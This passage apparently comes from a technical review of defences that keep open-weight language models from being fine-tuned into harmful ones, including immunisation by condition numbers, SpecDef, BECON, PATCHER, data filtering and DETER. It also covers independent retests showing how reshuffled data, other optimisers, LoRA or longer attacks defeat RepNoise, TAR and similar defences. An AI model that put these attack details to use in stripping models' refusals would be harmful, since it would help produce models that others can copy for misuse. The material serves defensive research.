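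If $K_H$ were $\text{diag}(9,1)$ instead, the same extractor would produce $\text{diag}(9,4)$ and make the harmful task easier too. Zheng and colleagues point out that when the two tasks' data vary most along the same directions, in the same order, no extractor can make one task harder and the other easier.

The Hessian here depends only on the inputs, not the labels, which is a serious obstacle for language models. If the alignment data and harmful data contain the same requests, $K_P$ and $K_H$ are identical, and so are the condition numbers for every possible $\theta$. As with the NTL objective, the solution is to treat the earlier tokens of the answer as part of the input.

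### The two regularisers

To find such an extractor, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the ordinary loss on the harmless task. For a matrix $S$ with no zero singular values, they are equivalent to

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\big), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{2}{\overline{\sigma^2}-\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

where $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average of the squared singular values. The first penalty, from earlier work by Nenov and colleagues, is zero when all the singular values are equal. The second approaches zero as the condition number goes to infinity. Training minimises

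$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}(H_H(\theta)) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}(H_P(\theta)) + \mathcal{L}_P(\omega,\theta)$$

with a weight on each penalty. $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the harmless loss and $\omega$ the classifier for the harmless task. In the two-input example, the successful extractor lowers $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ from 3.75 to 0 and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ from 0.05 to 0.003. Making every singular value ten times larger would also lower $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ without changing the condition number, so a low value is not proof of success.

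For linear extractors, Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises the harmful condition number, and that a small enough step on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers the harmless one. The proofs require a unique smallest or largest singular value and gradients rescaled by the inverse of the data matrix. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not cover both penalties at once. The proofs also do not cover deep networks or attackers who train the extractor as well.

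The experiments go further than the proofs. The table shows the factor by which each condition number changed, relative to the raw inputs for linear models and to the network before immunisation for deep networks. In a successful defence, the first figure is well above 1 and the second is no higher than 1.

| Model | Harmful task | Harmful factor | Harmless factor | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
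|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | House sale prices | 18.9 | 0.05 | – |
| Linear | Single MNIST digits | 6.3 | 0.15 | – |
| ResNet18 | Car models | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2, 62.4 |
| ResNet18 | Country of a photograph | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2, 65.0 |
| ViT | Car models | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8, 82.8 |
| ViT | Country of a photograph | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8, 83.2 |

The method succeeded on all 90 pairs of digits, while an earlier two-loop method, IMMA, succeeded on one. The paper's main measure is the factor by which the harmful task's condition number changed, divided by the same factor for the harmless task. It is 356 for house prices, but about half of the effect comes from making the harmless task easier. The harmful task's condition number rose by a factor of about 19, and the harmless task's fell by about the same factor. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number, as in the example,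 the attacker needs about 19 times as many steps for house prices and only 2.4 times as many for ResNet18 and cars. The paper includes no experiments on language models.

### Slowing all training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues treat resistance as the number of steps an attacker needs, and ask what a developer can do to increase it with a single change before release. Their central quantity is the smoothness constant $L$, which is at least as large as the largest curvature. For a convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after about

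$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ are the released weights and $\theta^*$ the attacker's goal. With a distance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 19 steps for $L = 2$ and 199 for $L = 200$. This too is a worst case, and a particular attack may finish sooner.

The paper considers three ways to slow the attacker. A defender could place the model near a poor minimum to trap training there, but such minima are rare, hard to find and easy to escape with random noise. The defender could also move the weights further from the attacker's goal, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Methods that try to do this by raising the harmful loss, such as plain NTL, have proved ineffective. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss so that the attacker has to use a tiny learning rate.

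Rosati and colleagues prove that a network's largest curvature is at least a product that includes the largest singular value of one of its weight matrices. Enlarging that singular value therefore raises the curvature, provided the neighbouring matrices are suitably aligned with it. Their method, SpecDef, enlarges the top singular values of a few layers by a factor $\alpha$ and compensates elsewhere to keep the model's outputs the same. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model takes under 15 seconds.

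In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, benchmark scores changed by at most 1 percentage point. With the factor $\alpha$ at one million, harmful fine-tuning diverged at all five learning rates tested and the harmfulness score stayed below 5 per cent. But a smaller factor could help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the unmodified model took 293 steps to pass 60 per cent, whereas the model with $\alpha$ at 1,000 averaged 67 per cent after 33 steps. The larger gradients sped up the optimiser before the curvature became high enough to stop it.

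SpecDef also prevents harmless fine-tuning, so it meets the stability condition but fails trainability. It isn't a form of non-transferable learning, because it doesn't distinguish between source and target. The SpecDef paper, citing Zheng and colleagues, suggests that later work might tie particular singular values to particular data, but it does not attempt this.

### Accidental misuse and motivated attackers

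Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a security regime, where someone is trying to defeat the defence. In the safety regime, a large delay may be enough, because a company that weakens a model's refusals by accident has no reason to look for a way round the defence.

For the security regime, the paper proves that a defender who wants to raise the curvature without limit, while keeping the outputs almost unchanged, can do so only through the weight matrices. The proof assumes a feed-forward network with bounded inputs and activation functions that, like their first two derivatives, do not amplify signals much. An attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training with a linear increase in the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the rate of convergence cannot guarantee security,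 although the extra resources needed may deter attackers with little skill or money.

The paper applies this conclusion to every open-weight defence that works by lengthening harmful training, but its theorems cover only changes that leave the model's outputs almost the same. TAR and RepNoise alter what the model does, so the paper's case against them relies on experiments and its discussion of the three ways to slow an attacker. The theorems also do not rule out defences that work by means other than delay. The paper mentions encryption and hardware checks as possibilities.

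### Removing information does not guarantee a delay

The theoretical argument for RepNoise depends on removing information about harmful text from a model's activations. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask whether the amount of this information left at release can guarantee a slow recovery. They define recovery time as the first fine-tuning step at which the expected harmful loss falls to a chosen threshold. A guarantee would be a minimum recovery time, calculated from the released model, that holds for every permitted attack.

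Mutual information alone can't determine how quickly a model will learn a harmful target, because models with the same information can learn at different speeds. In one example, a model has a single parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. It trains once towards a harmful target $Y$, either 1 or −1, and otherwise towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, $\theta$ ends at $0.5Y$ if the harmful example comes last and at about $0.016Y$ if five harmless examples follow it. The sign of $\theta$ reveals $Y$ in both cases, so both models contain the same information about $Y$. But an attacker who trains on $Y$ at a rate of 0.1 needs 5 steps to bring the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-Y)^2$ down to 0.05 in the first case and 11 in the second.

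In another construction, the released features contain no information about the harmful labels, yet one step of training recovers the task. These examples show that a proof of resistance would also have to account for how the model changes during training. Because the models are deliberately simple, they do not show that removing information is useless in practice.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

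The condition number has a similar weakness, because it doesn't depend on where training starts. In the two-parameter example with $k = 1{,}000$, if the developer releases the model at $u = 1$, $v = 1$, the harmful loss starts at 500.5 and one step reduces it to 0.5. The attacker would need thousands more steps to reach the exact minimum but has already removed 99.9 per cent of the loss. If the developer instead releases the model at $u = 0$, $v = 1$, the loss starts at 0.5 and is still 0.41 after 100 steps.

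Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make this point in general form. They describe a large condition number as necessary for slow convergence but not sufficient, because harmful loss can still fall quickly where its gradient is large. For learning rates $\eta$ below $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$, they derive a lower limit on the loss that remains:

$$h(\theta_{t+1})-h^* \ge \left(1-\tfrac1\kappa\right)^{t+1}\big(h(\theta_0)-h^*\big) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{\sigma_{\min}\eta}{2}\right)\sum_{i=0}^{t}\left(1-\tfrac1\kappa\right)^{t-i}\lVert\nabla h(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

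Here $h^*$ is the lowest possible harmful loss. A higher condition number raises the first term, and smaller gradients shrink the second term, which is subtracted. A defender should therefore also place the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss has little slope. The printed sum starts at $i=1$, but the derivation also requires the first gradient.

Rosati and colleagues doubt that flattening the harmful loss would help, since an attacker can cross flat ground with a higher learning rate. The two-parameter example suggests that the views are compatible, because the plateau and the high condition number each make the other more useful. If $k$ were 1, an attacker starting from $u = 0$, $v = 1$ could use a learning rate of 1 and finish in one step. With $k = 1{,}000$, that learning rate would make any slight error in $u$ grow, so the attacker cannot use it to move quickly along the flat direction.

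The proof that a high condition number is necessary assumes a loss that curves upwards everywhere and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Real attackers usually use Adam or a variant, which scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients and so partly cancels the effect of small gradients. In the one-parameter example used earlier for simulated attacks, a flat region delayed training by roughly 45 steps, even though a model with one parameter has no second direction to compare and so cannot have a high condition number.

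### BECON

The resulting method, BECON, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2 - \lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

The plateau term measures how much the harmful loss falls after one simulated step of length $\rho$, as in Booster, with more weight on the examples whose loss changes most. For a small step, the fall is about $\rho$ times the length of the harmful gradient, so a gradient of length 3 and a $\rho$ of 0.1 give a fall of about 0.3. Like Booster, BECON relies on the alignment loss to preserve the model's refusals.

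The last two terms stand in for the condition number, which would take too much computation for a large model. BECON splits each batch of harmful data into groups of four examples and computes a gradient $g_k$ for each group. Up to a constant, the largest squared gradient length is a lower bound on the largest singular value of an approximate Hessian, and the smallest is an upper bound on its smallest nonzero singular value. This is a rough substitute, since a batch of 16 has only four groups. Lengthening one group's gradient also works against the plateau term, which Nguyen and colleagues weight 50 times as heavily.

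The first tests imitate a fine-tuning service whose customers submit 1,000 examples, 20 per cent of them harmful. The table gives harmful scores, in per cent, for Booster and then BECON.

| Model | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.3, 11.2 | 15.9, 13.6 | 9.1, 3.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 28.5, 16.2 | 19.2, 4.2 | 22.1, 8.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0, 3.3 | 3.5, 2.9 | 2.2, 2.5 |

Both methods had similar accuracy on the customer's task. Antibody, an earlier method from the same group, had lower harmful scores on all three tasks with the Llama model, but it also changes the customer's fine-tuning.

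Most of BECON's benefit comes from the plateau term. On GSM8K, the harmful score was 23.9 per cent with ordinary training, 20.1 with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4 with the plateau term alone and 3.7 with both. These results support the argument that the condition number is not enough, but they are harder to reconcile with the claim that it is necessary.

For the open-weight setting, Nguyen and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with harmful data only, using LoRA.

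| Attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passes at 1e-5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 passes at 1e-5 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 passes at 1e-5 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 passes at 1e-5 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| 5 passes at 5e-5 | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| 5 passes at 1e-4 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| 5 passes at 1e-3 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

BECON was the best of the three against mild attacks, and RepNoise did better against moderate ones. The paper describes BECON as still resisting many of the strongest attacks, but its scores against them are within a few points of the others. An attacker who holds the weights can choose to use these attacks. Each score comes from a single run.

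Before any attack, BECON left accuracy on MMLU almost unchanged but lowered it on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 76.3 to 71.7 per cent. After harmless fine-tuning, the defended model was more accurate than the original on AGNEWS (88.5 vs 84.1 per cent) and less accurate on GSM8K (16.0 vs 18.2 per cent).

Nguyen and colleagues also combined BECON with NPO to remove knowledge of biological weapons from Zephyr-7B. After the attacker retrained the model on 60 examples of the removed material, its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 63 per cent with NPO alone and 36 per cent with BECON added.

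The BECON paper says that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and expects it to protect less well against harms unlike those in its training data. The paper suggests that the similar scores under the strongest attacks reflect a limit common to current open-weight defences, citing Rosati and colleagues' result on convergence rates.

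## Independent tests and the move into pretraining, 2024 to 2026

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from the teams that designed them, who also chose the attacks used to test them. From late 2024, other researchers repeated and varied the published tests, and much of the reported protection disappeared. Some teams have since tried to build protection into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large general collection.

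### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes a model's activations for harmful answers towards random noise, and TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. The original papers had stated which attacks each defence should withstand, and the retests mostly stayed within those limits. Qi and colleagues compare such limits with those used in certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

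Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise using the released model and the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the attack examples, which the original code presented in a fixed order. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Rosati and colleagues had reported scores of no more than 0.12 at the higher rate. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they kept the fixed order, so the original figures were accurate but depended on one arrangement of the data.

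An attacker can exploit this by repeating the attack and keeping the best result. If a single run has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent runs have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Rosati and colleagues had already found that RepNoise was sensitive to the seed used to train the defence. A developer can check for that before release but cannot control the attacker's seed.

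Qi and colleagues also defeated TAR's safeguard against knowledge of biological weapons by changing the random seed. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, using an updated model at the request of TAR's developers. Results for one or both defences also changed when the team ran the same attack with different training software, made small changes to the training settings, or altered the template around the test questions. They did not retest TAR's version for refusals because its reported benefit was only marginal.

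The claims for TAR have also varied. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the abstract of their paper at the 2025 ICLR conference, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Despite the retests, Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may make attacks harder in some cases. But they judge defences by the worst case, because one successful attack can produce a harmful model that others can copy.

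### Fifteen defences and four templates

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if a defence works against the attack its developers tested, but the attacker keeps training. They reviewed 15 defences and argue that all of them add something to the same alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the loss on refusals and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on harmless tasks. They sort the additions into four templates.

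The first template trains the model to stay aligned when something disturbs its weights or activations by a limited amount:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted disturbances. Vaccine, which disturbs activations during alignment, is one of six defences in this group.

The second template tries to remove harmful information:

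$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta;D_h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the harmful loss and $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes structure from the activations for harmful data $D_h$. RepNoise belongs here. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the plain NTL objective.

The third template simulates an attack and sets a requirement for the resulting weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;D_h)$$

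MLAC, TAR, Booster and Antibody use this formula to keep the model safe after the simulated attack, while CTRAP uses it to make the attacked model useless.

The fourth template links progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta;D_h,D_c)$$

where $D_c$ is harmless data. SEAM does this through opposing gradients, and SDD by training the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests.

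The templates overlap. AntiDote, a defence that trains against generated LoRA updates, appears under the first template in the paper's table but under the third in the text. KT-IPA combines the second and third, since it alters activations and also trains against simulated attacks.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that every template protects only against an attacker who moves the weights a short distance, trains for a few steps, or encounters the features that existed when the developer built the defence. They argue that enough training moves the weights out of the protected region. The argument is informal and does not predict how long the protection will last. Experiments are needed to test the claim, because a region could be so large that no practical attack would leave it.

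### The 72 defended runs

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to each of four open-weight models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. The defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. SAM-unlearning trains a model not to give unwanted answers while disturbing its weights, so that the change is harder to reverse.

They attacked every model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, for three passes through the data and at three learning rates. This gave 72 runs with a defence and 12 without. They tested each model at 21 points during the attack. An automatic judge scored each answer to 1,000 new harmful requests for how useful it was for the harmful purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured capability with 600 questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU.

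In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average. In most runs, the score rose during the first pass through the training data, over the same range of data as for the undefended model, so any delay was short. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

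"More harmful in all 72 runs" is a weak criterion on its own, because the smallest rise in harmfulness was 0.022. An attacker also wants a capable model, and some runs made the model less capable. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate, with capability measured as percentage accuracy.

| Model and defence | Final harmfulness | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 45.1, 53.7 |
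| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 57.4, 50.1 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 45.5, 25.5 |
| Zephyr, VAA | at most 0.069 | 42.5, 37.8 |

The Vaccine model became more capable during the attack, possibly because the training reversed some of the damage from the defence. CTRAP should have made Zephyr collapse, but the model lost only about 7 percentage points of accuracy and became very harmful, which suggests that the collapse does not always happen. Qwen3 with VAA ended near the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, which is closer to the result a self-destructive defence aims for, although VAA is meant to preserve refusals.

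### Why VAA on Zephyr was an exception

Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) is based on the observation that harmful fine-tuning makes a model forget some refusals more easily than others. The developer first runs a trial attack and divides the alignment data into examples the model forgets and examples it retains. Training then emphasises whichever group the model currently handles worse, while disturbing the model's weights as in the first template.

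Suppose a tenth of the alignment examples have a loss of 2.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. The average is only 0.29, so ordinary training might appear almost finished. VAA would concentrate on the group with the loss of 2.0.

On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout every attack, but the defended model's accuracy at release was 42.5 per cent, compared with 66.4 for the undefended model. This loss is a serious failure of the stability condition. It also makes the low harmfulness score harder to interpret, because the judge scores useful answers higher and a weaker model may be unable to write them. VAA gave no comparable protection on Llama-3.1, where its final harmfulness score was almost the same as the others.

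The experiment was also limited to one seed per run, one harmful dataset and one training objective. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings for four of the defences partly by performance on the same capability questions they used in the final test. They had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which its developers designed to remove knowledge of biology, not to preserve refusals.

The 72 runs included no defence from the second template, so they provide no evidence about RepNoise or KT-IPA. They also left out TAR and SEAM. The attack was fairly simple and used no harmless data to preserve the model's ability, so a more careful attacker might have avoided some of the losses in capability. The attack also stopped after three passes, and VAA's protection of Zephyr might have failed with more.

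### Training against longer attacks

A defender could respond by simulating stronger attacks. TAR does this at great expense, because it runs new simulated attacks for every update of the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses the result of each attack many times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune every parameter of the copy on harmful data for 300 steps.
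2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked weights. The difference, $\delta$, is the attack vector.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse both with and without $\delta$ added to its weights.
4. Repeat the cycle, for a total of 15 rounds.

The loss in the third step is

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)$$

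with $\alpha = 0.5$. The whole procedure needs 4,500 attack steps. A new attack of 300 steps for each of the 15,000 defence steps would need 4.5 million.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and a refusal loss of $w^2/2$, and the attack adds 3 to the weight. At $w=0$ the model refuses perfectly at release, but its loss after the attack is 4.5. With $\alpha=0.5$, training moves the weight to −1.5, where the loss is 1.125 both before and after the attack. With $\alpha=1$, training moves the weight to −3, so the model refuses perfectly after the attack but has a loss of 4.5 at release. Real models have many more parameters and may not face such a stark trade-off, but in the PATCHER experiments $\alpha=1$ could make the released model incoherent.

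Reusing $\delta$ is an approximation, because the same attack would move the weights differently once the defence has changed them. The paper shows that, for small learning rates, this adds only a second-order term to an upper limit on the error in the defender's gradient. Another result explains why longer simulations help. If the real attack lasts $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and the simulation $T_{\text{train}}$, the relative error $\sigma$ satisfies

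$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the harmful and refusal losses, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the refusal gradient.

Suppose that $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+G$ are both 0.0005, and the real attack lasts 500 steps. Ignoring the smaller terms, simulating 50 steps limits the error to 0.475, and simulating 300 limits it to 0.35. But the first term remains even if the simulation is as long as the attack, and for an attack of 2,000 steps it alone would equal 1. The guarantee of improvement requires an error below 1, so longer simulations cannot extend it to attacks of every length.

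The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and an attack of 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The researchers started from base models to avoid the effects of existing safety alignment. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 20.9 per cent with PATCHER and 51.1 per cent with ordinary refusal training. It was 54.9 per cent with Booster, 64.3 per cent with Vaccine and 88.1 per cent with TAR, although the researchers shortened TAR's training to match the budget of the other methods. On Llama3-8B, PATCHER lowered the average from 76.8 to 46.0 per cent.

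These figures come from one grader, Qwen3-Max. When the researchers had four other models grade the answers from the main test, PATCHER's advantage was much smaller. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent.

| Grader | Ordinary refusal training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 16.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 10.2 |
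| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

PATCHER does better with every grader, but a gap of 3 to 6 points is about as large as its variation between runs. The graders other than Qwen3-Max may have been too lenient. When a student checked a sample of the answers, 74 to 81 per cent of those Qwen3-Max had counted as harmful were harmful. Even so, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

PATCHER also depends on how closely the real attack resembles the simulated one. Changing only the optimiser raised the average attack success rate from 4.0 to 44.9 per cent, and using LoRA with a higher learning rate raised it above 60 per cent. When the harmful examples came from another collection, attacks succeeded on AdvBench 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for ordinary refusal training. The researchers suggest simulating more kinds of attack, but an attacker can still choose one the defender left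 out.

PATCHER takes 2.25 hours to train the small model, or 1.55 hours if the attack and defence run in parallel on separate GPUs. Ordinary refusal training takes 1 hour. Harmless full fine-tuning still worked well, and the defended model reached 29.6 per cent accuracy on the mathematics problems, but with LoRA at the standard rate it reached only 16.6 to 20.0 per cent.

Protection improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, but lengthening it further added little. The results also provide little evidence on Zloczower and colleagues' objection, because their attacks showed the model harmful examples 27,000 times, counting repeats, while the main PATCHER test did so about 1,600 times.

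### Missing knowledge and refusal

All these defences start with a model that has already learned from harmful text. Developers may be able to prevent some of that learning during pretraining, which gives a different kind of protection from refusal. A model that has never read about how to modify a virus may agree to explain it but get the answer wrong, whereas a model that refuses may still know the answer.

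Fine-tuning affects these two models differently. An attacker can restore compliance by changing only how the model uses what it knows, which took about 100 examples in 2023. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find suitable material and teach it to the model. But missing knowledge offers little protection against requests that need no expertise. A model can use its general understanding of people and diaries to suggest how to read a flatmate's diary, and no developer could remove that understanding without ruining the model.

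### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing dangerous biology from pretraining data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

Their filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a blocklist, which they built by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 specialised documents. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which decides whether it is about the unwanted subject. About 92 per cent of documents skip the classifier, so it used only about 0.8 per cent as much computation as training the model.

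In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, so some of these documents must have been harmless biology, but they observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

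The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best defences they applied after pretraining. The 300 million tokens are still a small amount of training by a developer's standards, about 0.05 per cent of the tokens in the original run.

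They measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, which TAR's developers also used. To save computation, they had stopped training the unfiltered model at 50 per cent accuracy on these questions, well below the 70.5 per cent of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. There was therefore less knowledge for filtering to suppress than there would be in a stronger model.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, the representation-rerouting baseline from the TAR paper, gave some protection against this. But every combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

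The experiment did not test refusals. The researchers left out instruction tuning because the models only needed to answer test questions, so the results cannot show whether a filtered chat model would keep refusing after harmful fine-tuning. Filtering also does not help a developer who already has a trained model, unless they repeat the pretraining.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

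Filtering does not control how the model behaves on the removed subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the removed text to train the model away from that subject. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the closest subject the model should retain.

They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the pretraining tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step that raised the model's prediction loss on the most strongly medical part of the removed text. This alternation has much the same aim as the plain NTL objective, with the remaining text as the source domain and medical text as the target.

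Raising the loss without limit had caused trouble in many earlier methods, but here it worked better than six alternatives, including one that stopped raising the loss on a token once the model considered it less likely than a random guess. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this is because ordinary pretraining continually restores useful predictions elsewhere. They also kept separate optimiser records for the two kinds of step. With shared records, the smallest model's loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and most of the extra medical loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, a false success similar to one seen during TAR's development.

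Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by how much medical research text an attacker needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model on similar text. The attacker used whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. The table gives the amount of text in millions of tokens. Token filtering hides individual medical words, and RMU is an unlearning method that they applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

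| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 20.36 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. Its advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but the trend is based on four sizes and one pretraining run per setting. Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression at the largest size to limit damage to general ability.

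The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01 per cent of the number used to pretrain the model. Every method in the comparison eventually failed by this measure. On medical test questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering until the end of the longest attacks, but had lost its lead over token filtering by then.

Document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million, but the two studies used different tests. The test here measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as soon as the model learns their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues used expert questions, which require facts to answer. The studies also differ in subject, filter and model size, so their token counts are not comparable.

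DETER's main drawback is that it weakens the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. On biology questions, the largest model's loss on the correct answers was 0.59 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher for document filtering alone. On general questions, its loss was 0.16 higher, compared with 0.03 for filtering. Starting suppression after 60 per cent of pretraining made the 521-million-parameter model more resistant, but worse at biology. If a developer applied the method to dangerous biology, the model would probably lose some legitimate biology knowledge too.

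### Blocking all unauthorised fine-tuning

Filtering and suppression both require the developer to know which subject to block. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement by making a model hard to fine-tune for any purpose without the developer's permission.

In Wang and colleagues' method, private mask pre-training, a short warm-up first identifies the 70 per cent of parameters with the largest gradients. The developer then trains only these parameters and freezes the other 30 per cent. When publishing the weights, the developer keeps the list of trained parameters, called the mask, secret. Authorised users receive the mask and fine-tune only those parameters. Anyone else has to adjust all the parameters together, which the researchers expect to disrupt what the model has learned.

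Their theory does not establish this. They claim that a small enough step of unauthorised fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by at least $c\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ a positive constant. But the frozen parameters never reached a minimum, so the loss still has a slope along them, and they acknowledge in the proof sketch that this slope could raise or lower the loss. For small steps, slope matters more than curvature. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10, a step of 0.01 changes the loss by 0.01 through the slope but only 0.0005 through the curvature. The theory also concerns the pretraining loss, whereas an attacker cares about performance on the new task.

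In the experiments, the method made fine-tuning less effective but did not block it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a model with about 1.1 billion parameters before and after full fine-tuning without the mask, on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Task | Ordinary pretraining | Private mask |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 50.7, 83.1 | 50.8, 76.0 |
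| QQP (duplicate questions) | 36.8, 86.5 | 38.7, 78.2 |
| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 50.6, 79.4 | 50.7, 63.8 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 36.8, 71.2 | 32.8, 59.5 |
| RTE (a smaller set of the same kind) | 52.7, 54.2 | 53.8, 46.6 |

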